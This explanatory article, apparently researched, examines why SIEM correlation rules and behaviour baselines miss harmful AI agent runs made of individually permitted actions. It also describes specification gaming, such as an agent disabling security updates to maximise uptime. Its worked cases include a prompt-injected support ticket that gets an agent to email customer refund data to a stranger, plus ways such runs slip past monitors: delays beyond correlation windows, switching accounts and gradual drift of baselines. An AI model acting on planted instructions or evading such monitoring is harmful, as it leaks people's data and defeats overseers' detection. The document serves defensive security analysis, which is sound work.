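# Why security log monitoring (SIEM) struggles with AI agent runs made of individually authorized actions

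## What a SIEM watches and what an AI agent does

Security information and event management (SIEM) software gathers logs from many systems, puts them in a common format and raises alerts when something in them looks wrong. Security teams use it to monitor networks too large to check machine by machine. An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling outside functions. For example, it might query a database, write a file and then send an email. These actions leave log entries, which the SIEM can collect. But an agent can do damage through a series of actions that each pass their permission check and look ordinary on their own. Whether a SIEM can catch this depends on what gets logged and how the SIEM processes the logs.

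### How a log line becomes an alert

A SIEM first collects copies of the records that firewalls, laptops, servers and business applications each write, and stores them in one place. Some records never reach it. *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate's guide for practitioners, gives the example of an organisation that has twelve directory servers (the machines that manage accounts and logins) but forwards logs from only ten, so the SIEM cannot detect what happens on the other two.

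Normalization comes next. One product writes a network address into a field named "src_ip" and another into "sourceAddress", so a rule that tests one name misses events that use the other. The SIEM maps both onto a single field and puts all timestamps on one clock. This leaves an event with a handful of standard fields. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, list them as actor, action, resource and outcome: who did what to which object, and whether it worked. (Both work at Splunk, which sells a SIEM.)

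The software then checks the events against rules and a baseline. The rules describe activity that the team already considers suspicious, in a single event or across several. The baseline describes normal activity for the network and its accounts, and the SIEM flags departures from it. A baseline takes at least several weeks to build. According to the Directorate's guide, if an intruder is already inside the network during those weeks, the team may accept the intruder's activity as normal.

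When a rule matches, the SIEM raises an alert, and a human analyst reviews the surrounding events and decides whether there was a real incident. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, teams more often collect too much log data than too little. Their rules then match harmless activity, and the resulting "alert fatigue" leads analysts to miss real incidents or get to them late. Any new detector for agents would add to the demands on analysts' limited time.

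### The agent's loop and the permission check

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding, the ordinary software that equips the model with tools. The scaffolding gives the model a text containing the agent's standing instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools. The model produces either a reply or a tool call, which is a function name with arguments. The scaffolding executes the call, appends the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final reply.

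The loop produces a run. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agent security, represents the run as an ordered sequence (ξ₁, ξ₂, …, ξₙ), in which each element is a user query, a tool call with its arguments, a tool's result or a reply from the agent.

The model receives tool results in the same text as its instructions, so if a tool returns a document that contains a command, the model may treat it as an instruction. In an attack called prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text where the agent will read it, which doesn't require a stolen password.

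A permission check runs after the model outputs a call and before the call executes. It takes the caller's identity, the tool and sometimes the arguments, and returns "allow" or "deny". *Bounded Agents* (2026) reviews the usual types (role-based access, attribute-based access and per-tool allowlists) and points out that none of them takes sequences into account. They check each request separately against a fixed policy.

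That weakness existed before agents. A clerk allowed to read customer records and send email could always combine the two. But a stranger cannot normally redirect a clerk by writing a sentence in a complaint form, and clerks work more slowly than agents. Agents make hundreds of tool calls a minute, according to *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a proposed specification for systems that check an agent's actions before they take effect.

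### Two runs, one pattern in the log

For example, a firm might allow its support agent to read tickets, query the customer database, write files and send email, all under one service account, "svc-support".

In run A, a manager asks the agent to send a summary of the quarter's refunds to the firm's outside auditor. The agent reads the refund queue, looks up the customers, writes the summary to a file and emails it to the auditor.

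In run B, a clerk asks the agent to work through the refund queue. One ticket, from a stranger, has an ordinary complaint followed by a line telling the agent to compile a summary of the quarter's refunds and email it to an address in the ticket. The agent reads the queue, looks up the customers, writes the summary to a file and emails it to the stranger.

After normalization, the logs look like this:

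```
Run A
2026-09-14 10:02:11  svc-support  ticket.read   refund-queue        allowed
2026-09-14 10:02:15  svc-support  db.query      customers           allowed
2026-09-14 10:02:24  svc-support  file.write    refund-summary.csv  allowed
2026-09-14 10:02:31  svc-support  email.send    external-recipient  allowed

Run B
2026-09-15 10:41:07  svc-support  ticket.read   refund-queue        allowed
2026-09-15 10:41:12  svc-support  db.query      customers           allowed
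2026-09-15 10:41:20  svc-support  file.write    refund-summary.csv  allowed
2026-09-15 10:41:28  svc-support  email.send    external-recipient  allowed
```

The account, tools, order of tool calls, resources and outcomes match, and an analyst would not remark on the differences in timing. The differences that matter are the wording of one ticket, the email's recipient and whose purpose the email served.

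A mail server's own log would hold the full address, and a firm with a list of approved recipients could use it to stop run B. This is a good, cheap defence, but it works only if somebody has already put the auditor on the list. It fails when the injected line contains a destination that is already on the list and that the attacker can read.

Errico objects that SIEMs register an "API call" when the event that matters is an agent reading the database and then emailing customer data to an outside address. The objection is fair, but the fuller description also fits run A, where the manager asked for this. A rule that fires on a database read followed by an outside email will fire on both runs. Errico proposes comparing each action with the user's request and with what the agent has read so far, which requires information that neither log contains.

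*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) argues that a detector does better to examine the incoming text than the final logs. If the logs depend on the attacker's objective only through the text and its execution, they cannot contain more information about that objective than the text did. The argument is sound within its limits, but the paper uses SIEM as an analogy and did not test one. For run B, "incoming text" must also include what the tools return, since the clerk's request was innocent. The argument also does not cover harm that nobody wrote into the text.

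### What permission for every step leaves open

Let a run consist of actions a₁, …, aₙ, taken in states s₁, …, sₙ. Let auth(sᵢ, aᵢ) be the permission check on a single action, and let Φ be the policy that the firm holds for the run as a whole. The central claim is then:

auth(sᵢ, aᵢ) = allow for every i does **not** imply that the run satisfies Φ.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "compositional authorization failure" for a case where every check passes but Φ still fails. Its Φ has five parts: actions must stay within the user's task; disclosures may depend only on what the declared purpose covers; outputs may not derive from untrusted sources in forbidden ways; each disclosure, and all disclosures together, must stay within what people consented to; and the agent may use delegated authority only after a fresh check. Run B breaks the first part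 because the clerk never asked for an email to a stranger.

An agent can violate a policy through individually permitted actions even when no attacker is involved. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi et al., 2026) describes a purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time without approval and up to $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, each within the $100 limit, but the $270 total exceeds the daily limit.

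The gap exists only for checks that have just the current action and the account's permissions to go on. A check that also had the running total would deny the third purchase at once. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) defines acceptable behaviour step by step. A run preserves intent when C(aₜ, hₜ, P) = 1 for every step t, where aₜ is the action, hₜ is the context at that step and P is a written profile of what the agent is for. This check still judges one action at a time, but it uses the context and the agent's purpose to do so.

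Pandey and colleagues measured the difference on a live agent, built on the open-weights model Qwen3-30B, in a calendar task where consent capped the total amount it could disclose. With no guard, the agent exceeded the cap in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it did so in 20 of 60, which was not a measurable improvement. With a guard that added up the disclosures, it never exceeded the cap, and the guard blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the cap under any condition. The tasks are synthetic, so the rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in a company, but they do show that the improvement came from keeping a running total rather than from extra caution about each step.

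Some violations do not show up even in a complete record of one run. Suppose a scheduling assistant may reveal which hours are free, but the reasons other hours are busy must not affect its answer. It offers slot 10 when a busy block is an ordinary meeting, and slot 11 when the same block is a confidential interview. Each offer looks harmless on its own, and the leak is visible only by comparing the two runs. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any violation of this kind.

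Nine language models also judged such pairs of runs, in thirty trials each. When they judged one action at a time, eight of the models never objected, and Kimi-K2.6 blocked a step in three trials, about as often as it blocked harmless ones. When they could see both runs, Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17 of the thirty pairs, and the other eight models flagged all of them.

Run B is an easier case than the calendar leak, because anyone who read the clerk's request, the ticket and the email would spot the problem from that run alone. The analyst, however, has only four log lines.

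### Attack, mistake, or the agent's own choice

An outside attacker caused run B. The Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe a similar scenario on a larger scale in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). A procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to modify contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, because every action is taken under the agent's trusted identity and the audit logs "appear legitimate". Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone with little authority gets a program with more authority to act for them.

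The same four log lines could come from an honest mistake, such as when the manager writes "send it to the auditor" and the agent picks the firm that held the contract until last year. Sometimes no one in particular has made a mistake. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurance workflow in which accounts with more than $250,000 of past losses must go to a manager. The check runs when the file shows $210,000. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, raising the total above the limit, but the check doesn't run again.

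The agent may also choose a means that nobody would have approved. If the manager wants the auditor's query closed today and the summary leaves one figure in doubt, the agent might attach the complete customer records to settle it. The Directorate's agentic guidance gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. This is specification gaming, in which an agent meets the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. NIST lists it separately from adversarial attacks, as a risk from uncompromised models.

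When a request is vague, it is hard to tell whether an agent made a mistake or chose a bad means of carrying it out. For monitoring, it matters more to distinguish both from an attack. A detector can search for the foreign text that a prompt injection leaves somewhere in the run, but a filter for injected instructions will not flag an agent that misreads its own manager, because that run contains no such text. Better logs do not establish the cause either. Mishra and Sharad propose tying every event to its delegation, meaning the grant of authority under which the agent acted, but they state that their scheme does not infer whether a deviation reflects intent, error or manipulation.

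### How to measure a detector

The true positive rate is the share of harmful runs that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are harmful. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate, 2 × precision × rate ÷ (precision + rate), so it is high only when both are high. These measures all depend on the threshold, the score above which the detector raises an alert. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that the detector ranks a random harmful run above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

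Copty and colleagues at Microsoft tested a detector that compares a finished run with a profile of the agent's purpose. On more than 10,000 runs from AgentDojo, a test suite that plants prompt injections in an agent's tasks, it reached an AUROC of 0.949, meaning it ranked a random harmful run above a random harmless one about 95% of the time. The AUROC doesn't show how many of an analyst's alerts would be false, which depends on the threshold and on how rare harmful runs are among all the firm's agent runs. In a separate test, a classifier sorted requests into four classes, and adding the profile raised its average F1 from 45% to 79%. For requests that were outside the agent's job but had no hostile intent, F1 rose from 8% to 76%.

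## What signature and correlation rules can match

A signature rule is a fixed condition on the fields of a single log event. Many teams take theirs from Sigma, an open format with a large public collection of rules that SIEM products translate into their own query languages. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, explain that a Sigma signature tests each record on its own and carries nothing over from one event to the next. For the refund agent, a team might want an alert whenever the support account emails someone outside the firm:

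```
selection:
  actor:    svc-support
  action:   email.send
  resource: external-recipient
condition: selection
```

The rule fires only when all three tests hold at once. They hold for the last line of both runs, so it fires on both. If the team changes one test so that run A no longer matches, run B stops matching too, because the two runs differ only in their timestamps.

### Adding order and time

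A correlation rule tests several events together. *ARuleCon*, a system that translates rules between SIEM products, starts from the parts that the products have in common. *ARuleCon* (2026) lists tests on normalized fields, a time limit, counts with a threshold, and optional outside information such as a user's normal behaviour. Advanced rules use these parts to link events that each look harmless. Elastic's *Event correlation (EQL) rules*, the documentation for one such product, describes ordered sequences of events joined by a shared field. A rule of this type for the refund agent would be:

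```
first:   action = db.query    and  resource = customers
then:    action = email.send  and  resource = external-recipient
same:    actor
within:  10 minutes
```

The query and the email are 16 seconds apart in both runs, so this rule fires on both as well.

The rule also misses versions of run B that do the same damage. If the agent writes the file at 10:41 but emails it at 14:30, with the next batch of tickets, the emailing falls outside the ten-minute window and the rule raises no alert. The team could widen the window to a day, but a support agent queries the customer table all day, so almost every outside email would then match. Google's SIEM also limits the window to 48 hours, according to Google Cloud's *Match section syntax*.

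The agent might instead pass the file to a mailing service that has its own account, "svc-mail". The query and the email then have different actors, so the rule doesn't fire. Without the "same actor" condition, the rule would pair every customer query in the firm with every outside email sent in the following ten minutes. A run identifier would be a better way to link the two events, if both records contained it.

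### The rule as a two-state machine

Fred Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out what a monitor can enforce if it follows a program step by step and stops it before a forbidden step. One of his examples is a policy against sending messages after reading a file. He writes it as a machine with two states, and it carries over directly to the refund agent:

| Current state | Next event | New state |
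|---|---|---|
| Not read | Customer query | Read |
| Not read | Anything else | Not read |
| Read | Outside email | None: the machine rejects the run |
| Read | Anything else | Read |

Runs A and B take the same path. Each starts in "Not read" and stays there while the agent reads the ticket queue. The customer query moves it to "Read", writing the file leaves it there, and the machine rejects the email.

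This machine doesn't track time, so a four-hour delay doesn't affect it. The SIEM rule needs its ten-minute window because it groups events by account rather than by run. Without a window, every outside email from svc-support after a single customer query would trigger an alert. The alternative is to reset the machine at the start of each run, which requires knowing where runs start.

Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only what computer scientists call safety properties, which have three features:

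- The policy judges each execution by itself, without reference to other executions.
- Once a series of steps has broken the policy, no later step can repair it. The monitor has to decide without knowing what comes next.
- Every execution that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps.

"No outside email after a customer query" has all three features, but "Customer data must not influence what outsiders receive" lacks the first, because it depends on what the agent would have sent if the data had been different. The calendar leak, where the offered slot gave away a confidential interview, violates this kind of policy. A monitor can only enforce a stricter policy instead, which also forbids some harmless executions. For example, the two-state machine rejects an email about the firm's opening hours if the agent looked up a customer first.

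A SIEM differs from the monitor in Schneider's proof in two ways. It keeps old runs and could compare them, so it avoids the first restriction. However, it normally reads the log after the action has taken effect, so it can report the email but not stop it.

### Where rules work well

Errico separates actions that a firm forbids outright, such as deleting a production database, from actions whose acceptability depends on context. A fixed rule is enough to detect forbidden actions, including forbidden sequences. If no legitimate task at the firm involves switching off the audit log and then deleting a backup, a two-state machine will catch every run that does this, provided that switching off the log is recorded. The rule works whether the sequence resulted from an attack, a mistake or the agent's own choice of method. If the machine is placed in front of the tools, it can also block the second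 step.

Rules can also keep totals, so they can catch the purchasing agent that overspent its daily limit. They take little compute to run. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured signature rules processing about a million events a second on one processor core.

The person who writes the rule still has to think of every way to do the forbidden thing. Schneider notes that his example machine works only if "Send" covers all the ways a program can send a message. For an agent, that might include sharing a document or filling in a web form. An agent may get around the rule without intending to, by picking another tool that does the job. Conventional rules have a similar weakness. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) found that small changes to a command were enough to get past almost half of a widely used set of Sigma rules from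 2021.

### Counting the sequences

*STAC* (Li, He et al., 2025) found that tool calls that look harmless in isolation can cause harm when combined. To catch such combinations with rules, a team has to specify them in advance.

An agent with 20 tools that takes six steps can produce 20⁶ = 64,000,000 ordered sequences of tools, even ignoring differences in their arguments. One reviewer judging a sequence every second, around the clock, would need about two years, so no team can go through them all and mark the harmful ones.

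This number overstates the difficulty in one respect, because a single rule can cover many sequences. Suppose the customer query and the outside email are two of the 20 tools. The two-state machine accepts the 19⁶ = 47,045,881 sequences with no customer query and the 6 × 19⁵ = 14,856,594 sequences that have a query but no outside email after the first query. It rejects the remaining 2,097,525, about 3% of the total. A team could also review all 380 ordered pairs of different tools and decide which to forbid, although this would miss harm that requires three particular steps or depends on an amount.

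The harder problem is that harmful and harmless runs can have the same sequence of tool calls. Even a complete list of tool sequences would have only one entry for both run A and run B. Marking that entry as harmful would block the manager's request, but marking it as harmless would let the stranger's email through.

### What happens after a false alarm

Alerts like the one on run A are common. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite figures from one security operations centre, where 49% of alerts correctly matched activity that had a business reason and only 0.01% came from real attacks.

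The usual response is to add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule doesn't fire. A more precise rule would be better, but as Dhananjeyan and Kumaran point out, the record often contains nothing that separates the harmless case from the harmful one. This is true of the refund logs, where an exclusion for svc-support removes the alerts on both run A and run B.

Such exclusions tend to stay in place. In nine years of changes to the public Sigma rule collection, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted 1,642 that added exclusions and 304 that removed them. They estimate that 86.7% of exclusions are still in force after three years. They suggest this is because teams review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion prevents the alerts that would prompt a review. Of the 329 attack techniques in the collection, 84 are covered by only one rule, and exclusions lasted just as long on those rules as on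 others.

Public rule histories suggest that experts don't settle on a final version of a detection rule. Long and Evans (2026) examined 6,859 rule histories from Sigma and Splunk in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*. About 56% of the rules had their detection logic changed at least once, and roughly a quarter to a third went back and forth between wider coverage and fewer false alarms. These counts come from a program that compares versions of each rule. One author checked a sample by hand and confirmed about 83% of the exclusions the program had found. Companies' private rules may have a different history.

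### Rules on data labels and recipients

Adding fields to the log improves monitoring of the refund agent more than adding steps to the rule. The firm could label its customer records and have the scaffolding attach the label to anything the agent produces from them. The rule would then fire only on labeled emails sent outside the firm, so the email about opening hours would not trigger it.

The label is hard to track through a language model, though. Once a customer record is in the model's text, ordinary software can't tell which words of the next email come from it. A cautious scheme labels everything the agent writes after the query, which is equivalent to the two-state machine. A looser scheme labels only copied records and misses paraphrases. Schneider's result also implies here that a monitor that can't measure influence exactly can catch every violation only if it also blocks some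 legitimate actions.

Even perfect labels would not separate run A from run B, because both emails contain the same refund summary, but a rule could separate them by recipient. The firm could keep a table of which addresses may receive documents with each label, so that refund summaries may go to the auditor and a customer's record may go to that customer. Run A would then pass and run B would raise an alert. The table is stricter than a general list of approved recipients, which might include the stranger because they are a customer. For an agent that sends a few kinds of document to a few known parties, the table probably solves most of the problem.

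The recipient table doesn't help when the manager needs to send the summary to a new law firm, or when it still lists last year's auditor. For new recipients, the firm could have managers log an approval and alert on any labelled email without one. SIEM rules can already do this. Elastic's sequence rules, for example, can detect a missing event, such as a login with no logout. But approvals take people's time, and Errico warns that people who have to approve many agent actions start to approve them without looking.

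### How rules perform in tests

The nearest independent measurement concerns conventional attacks on a company network. Canale simulated a network modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with about 415,000 log events a day, 26 types of attack, and harmless activity that resembles those attacks. One detector used signature rules, and a second used correlation rules with lookup tables and counts over time. A third used the same correlation rules after software had tuned them by recording which rules fired on harmless activity, and for which accounts or machines, and suppressing those alerts.

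| Rules | Attacks found | False alarms a day | Attacks found within a limit of ten false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | 73% | 4,640 | 0% |
| Correlation | 69% | 4,310 | 0% |
| Tuned correlation | 60% | 62 | 52% |

Correlation hardly helped without tuning. Tuning removed almost 99% of the correlation rules' false alarms and lowered the detection rate by nine percentage points, a tradeoff most teams would accept.

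These figures come from one author's simulation, in which every system keeps logs and every event has the identifiers needed to link it to others. Logs and identifiers are less complete in real networks, so rules would probably do worse there. The simulated attacks don't include an agent that follows instructions planted in a ticket, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often rules would catch run B.

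Canale also tested the rules on new types of attack. Sixteen of the attack types existed when the rules were tuned, and he wrote the other ten afterwards. The tuned rules found 85% of the attacks of the earlier types and 22% of the later ones. This gap is likely to matter more with agents, because they put together a new series of steps for each task, so an unfamiliar sequence can appear in the log without anyone writing a new attack.

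## What identity-anomaly detection measures

A SIEM's baseline of normal activity, unlike its rules, can catch an attack that nobody foresaw. Dorothy Denning set out this idea in *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), hypothesizing that people who exploit a system's weaknesses use it abnormally, so comparing activity with a record of normal use should expose them.

Denning's audit records have much the same fields as the refund logs: a subject, an action, an object, any error, the resources used and the time. The software uses these records to build a profile of each user, such as how many files the user reads in a session. One of her tests flags any count more than d standard deviations from the user's average. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1/d² of counts lie that far out, so a limit of four standard deviations flags at most one ordinary session in 16, provided the user's habits stay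 the same. Another test flags an event that rarely follows the one before it.

Vendors now sell this method as user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA), where an "entity" can be a server, an application or a service account. *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)*, in Microsoft's SIEM documentation, describes comparing an account with its own past, its peers and the whole organisation. The software ranks a user's 20 closest peers by shared security groups and mailing lists. Microsoft says the baselines cover ten days to six months of activity.

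### Surprise in bits

Microsoft ties its score for an activity to the probability that this particular user would perform it. Vendors use different formulas, but the standard way to turn such a probability into a score is:

surprise = −log₂ p(event given the account's history)

The score is measured in bits, and each halving of an event's probability adds one bit. An event that occurs in every run scores 0 bits, and one that occurs in half of the runs scores 1.

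Suppose 5% of the refund agent's runs include an outside email. Run A's email to the auditor and Run B's email to the stranger then both score −log₂ 0.05, or about 4.3 bits, because they are the same kind of event on the same account. Any threshold low enough to flag Run B also flags Run A and every other outside email.

The formula needs a nonzero probability for events that have never happened, since a probability of zero would give infinite surprise. One common estimate, after n runs without the event, is 1/(n + 2). A first outside email would then score about 10 bits after 1,000 runs, but only 3.6 bits after ten runs, less than the refund agent's routine emails score. A new agent's actions therefore can't score very high, however unusual they are. Exabeam's *Agent Behavior Analytics*, a white paper from a SIEM vendor, acknowledges that many agents exist for one operation and shut down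 before the software has a baseline for them.

One odd event rarely means much, so products add up the scores of several. In Splunk's SIEM, each departure from the baseline contributes to a risk score for the user or machine. But adding bits can overstate how unusual a run is when the events tend to occur together. Suppose an agent emails an outsider in 5% of its runs, which scores 4.3 bits, and writes a file in 10%, which scores 3.3 bits. The sum is 7.6 bits. If the agent always writes a file before it emails an outsider, though, the pair occurs in 5% of runs and should score only 4.3 bits.

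Canale, who also tested rules on his simulated company network, combined signals with a different formula: r ← 1 − (1 − r)(1 − w), where r is the account's current risk and w is the weight of the new signal, both between 0 and 1. Two signals of weight 0.5 raise the risk from 0 to 0.75, which is above his alert threshold of 0.7. The risk halves every six hours, so the same two signals an hour apart still raise it to 0.72. On an account that handles a thousand requests a day, the two signals could easily come from unrelated, harmless runs.

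The score for a single event can also differ from the score for a pattern of events. In an example from Microsoft, a user performs an operation in the company's cloud for the first time. The event scores high because it is new, but the score for behaviour across several events stays low because people occasionally perform new operations.

### What an agent's history leaves out

UEBA is useful for detecting stolen passwords when an account suddenly logs in from another country or an unknown laptop. Prompt injection produces no such sign, since run B came from the agent's own account on its usual server. Willbanks (2026), writing for Exabeam in *What Makes Agent Activity Harder to Detect*, identifies first-time actions and changes over a longer period as the signals, but run B need not contain either.

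The account's history may mix runs from several agents. Suppose an invoice-checking agent that never emails outsiders shares an account with a newsletter agent that always does, and each does half of the runs. If an attacker gets the invoice agent to email an outsider, the event scores 1 bit. If the invoice agent had its own account with 1,000 past runs, the same email would score 10 bits.

An agent may also use an employee's account, so the software has to work out which actions were the agent's. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested this on a Windows workstation. They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that isn't an AI model. Two rules that looked only at processes and connections flagged every twin. A detector that also identified the remote service flagged no twins and found each of the 12 synthetic agents in most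 of its runs. This small test covered whether a program is an agent, not whether it does harm. But a firm has to tell the agent's actions from the employee's before it can set a baseline for the agent.

Separate accounts would solve much of this, but not the changing mix of tasks, which is probably the deeper problem. A refunds clerk will mostly do refunds next week, whereas an agent does whatever it is asked to do next. The 5% figure for outside emails in the svc-support profile is an average over different kinds of requests. The chance of an outside email is close to 100% when a manager asks for an email to the auditor, and should be close to zero when a clerk asks the agent only to work through the refund queue.

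Even the same request can produce different tool calls. Exabeam warns in its white paper that two executions of one workflow may follow completely different sequences. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured less variation. Six models attempted each of 19 tasks ten times, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list of tool names into the other, then divided by the length of the longer list. Subtracting the result from one gives the similarity, which averaged 0.87, meaning roughly one call in eight changed.

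Call arguments varied more, with an average overlap of 0.69. For deliberately vague requests, tool-order similarity fell to 0.79 and argument overlap to 0.52. The models are older and the tasks short, so these numbers may not carry over to today's long runs. They do suggest that a baseline of tool order has some value. For models and tasks with a stable order, 90% of runs were correct, against 61% for the rest, so an unusual order may point to a malfunction. Checking the order would not flag run B, because it calls tools in the same order as run A.

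Finally, the firm may replace the model or rewrite the agent's instructions, and the old history then describes a different agent. Sharif (2026), in *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)*, a proposal to standardise UEBA for agents, recommends a 90-day baseline alongside a 24-hour one. If the firm edits the prompt every two weeks, the longer baseline covers six or seven versions of the agent. The shorter one adjusts quickly, but an attacker can exploit this by changing the agent's behaviour in small steps until harmful behaviour counts as normal. Sharif proposes an alert when the two baselines diverge, and a signed log entry for every update to the agent so that the software can recognise a sudden change that no update explains.

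### Wide and narrow baselines

A team has to decide how much detail a profile should keep. A profile with little detail treats all outside emails as one kind of event. If the refund agent does 1,000 runs a day and about 50 of them include an outside email, run B doesn't stand out.

A narrower baseline could include the recipient. An alert for every new recipient would catch run B, and would not flag run A if the agent had written to the auditor last quarter. But if nine in ten of the agent's outside emails answer customers it has never written to before, the alert would also raise about 45 false alarms a day.

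Scoring events by rarity doesn't help here, because for this agent the rarer emails happen to be the safer ones. Emails to new recipients occur in 4.5% of runs and score 4.5 bits, while emails to familiar recipients occur in 0.5% and score 7.6 bits. The manager's email to the auditor therefore looks more suspicious than the email to the stranger.

Adding more detail to a profile leaves too little data for each combination it tracks. With 20 tools, 24 hours of the day and ten kinds of task, a profile has 4,800 combinations. A thousand runs a day, with four calls each, produce 4,000 calls, or less than one per combination on average. Ordinary work would keep producing first-time events for weeks, and the team would either review them all or widen the baseline again.

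A narrow baseline can work well when activity is regular and the effect is large. In Canale's simulation, his detectors missed some data thefts that showed up only as an unusual volume in a single log. After he added a baseline for each account, table and hour, he caught 29 of 39. Such a baseline might also have caught run B if the line in the ticket had asked for the whole customer table instead of one quarter's refunds.

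Sharif's worked example is also favourable to detection. A shopping agent makes 95% of its payments by one method, typically for about $40. An injected instruction makes it send $5,000 to a new recipient by a rare method, repeatedly for 30 seconds. The method, recipient and event rate all depart from the baseline. A single $40 payment to a new recipient by the usual method would depart from it only in the recipient. Sharif accepts that the scheme cannot detect an agent whose harmful behaviour always stays within its baseline.

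Canale also measured how baselines perform overall, though for people, devices and ordinary services, not AI agents. The baselines detected 56% of attacks, with 317 false alarms a day. When limited to ten false alarms a day, they detected 7%, far fewer than his tuned correlation rules did. His baselines had only 12 hours to learn, so a product with months of history would probably do better. It is unknown whether agents would be easier or harder to profile than his simulated staff.

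### Agents as insiders

Vendors often compare agents with insiders, the employees and contractors who misuse their legitimate access. Splunk's *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep* argues that agents act like insiders because they have credentials and make decisions independently. It also argues that detection engineers can reuse their skill at building baselines. Exabeam (2025) places malfunctioning, misaligned and subverted agents alongside the traditional malicious, negligent and compromised insiders.

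The comparison between an agent and an employee holds for access, since neither has to break in. It is also a useful reminder for firms to limit that access and to name someone responsible for each agent.

A person's job, hours and colleagues tend to keep their behaviour steady for months, so an employee who decides to steal data may have to start doing things they have never done. The refund agent's behaviour, however, depends on the text it receives in each run. In run B, it could work normally until it read the ticket, send the email, and return to normal work on the next request, with no gradual change that would show up against a baseline.

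Comparing an agent with its peers has a similar weakness. Copies of the same agent share a model and a prompt, so an instruction that works on one copy will probably work on the others. If an attacker puts such an instruction in tickets that all the copies read, their behaviour changes together and no copy stands out.

*Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) argues instead that agents are in some respects more predictable than people because they work under programmed objectives and constraints. Yagubyan's results partly support this, since his agents mostly did the same thing when given the same request. A baseline could use that regularity for an agent with one fixed job, such as matching invoices to orders every night. For an agent that takes any request, the baseline would also have to record what the user asked for, which an account profile normally doesn't include.

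Insider detection also depends on someone working against the organisation behaving differently from their colleagues. *HBEE* (2026) tested this in a simulation where a language model played the insider. When the insider adapted to avoid notice, its position in a UEBA ranking did not detectably change, but its peers became less suspicious of it than of a random innocent colleague. This result is a stronger argument against relying on colleagues' suspicions than against UEBA. The simulated insider was also hiding something, unlike the refund agent in run B.

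### What vendors sell

Exabeam announced in September 2025 that its product would analyse data from Agentspace, Google's platform for workplace agents. BetaNews' *Exabeam delivers greater insight into behavior of AI agents* reports that the company claims to be the first to apply UEBA to AI agents. Securonix announced a competing feature in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Securonix enhances Unified Defense SIEM with AI agent detection*, the company says it analyses the behaviour of human and non-human identities to detect abnormal agent activity, risky tool calls and unusual prompts. The announcement doesn't explain how Securonix calculates what is abnormal.

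Exabeam's white paper gives more detail, and divides agents by how they connect to a firm's systems:

| Kind of agent | What Exabeam says it analyses | Limit that Exabeam acknowledges |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot run by an outside provider | The user's token use, volume of prompts, guardrail violations and tool calls | Covers only the user's dealings with the chatbot |
| Agent working across company systems | Order of tool calls, use of credentials, access to data | Actions appear under several credentials |
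| Agent with its own user account | The same behaviour as for a human user | Not practical for every agent |

The refund agent belongs in the middle row. Exabeam says it is still developing software to tag each operation by such agents with the agent's identity. The company recommends giving agents their own user accounts where possible, which is sensible whatever product a firm buys.

Exabeam's product pages conflict on whether the product builds baselines for agents. An undated page, *Agent Behavior Analytics (ABA)*, states that the product "does not baseline agent behavior". Another version from Exabeam claims that it does, and that it then detects misuse, drift and abnormal tool use. The product may have changed between the two. Exabeam also recommends tests for first-time actions, such as an account's first use of a tool, while a baseline is still forming. Unless these tests also tracked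 recipients, they would miss run B, because the refund agent had used all four tools before.

The Exabeam and Securonix announcements give no detection rate or false positive rate for agents. Help Net Security's *Exabeam brings AI-assisted security investigations to data that must stay on-premises* reports that Exabeam's own security team found the company's AI assistant triaged an average case in about ten minutes, compared with five hours for a human analyst. A buyer can't work out from that speed figure how many harmful runs the product would miss, or how often it would flag a manager's email to the auditor.

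## Finding which actions belong together

Runs A and B have so far appeared as four log lines each, with nothing else around them. A busy support agent may work on several requests at once, though. Suppose the manager's request and the clerk's arrive within seconds of each other, and the agent handles them in parallel:

```
2026-09-16 10:41:07  svc-support  ticket.read   refund-queue        allowed
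2026-09-16 10:41:08  svc-support  ticket.read   refund-queue        allowed
2026-09-16 10:41:12  svc-support  db.query      customers           allowed
2026-09-16 10:41:14  svc-support  db.query      customers           allowed
2026-09-16 10:41:20  svc-support  file.write    refund-summary.csv  allowed
2026-09-16 10:41:23  svc-support  file.write    refund-summary.csv  allowed
2026-09-16 10:41:28  svc-support  email.send    external-recipient  allowed
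2026-09-16 10:41:31  svc-support  email.send    external-recipient  allowed
```

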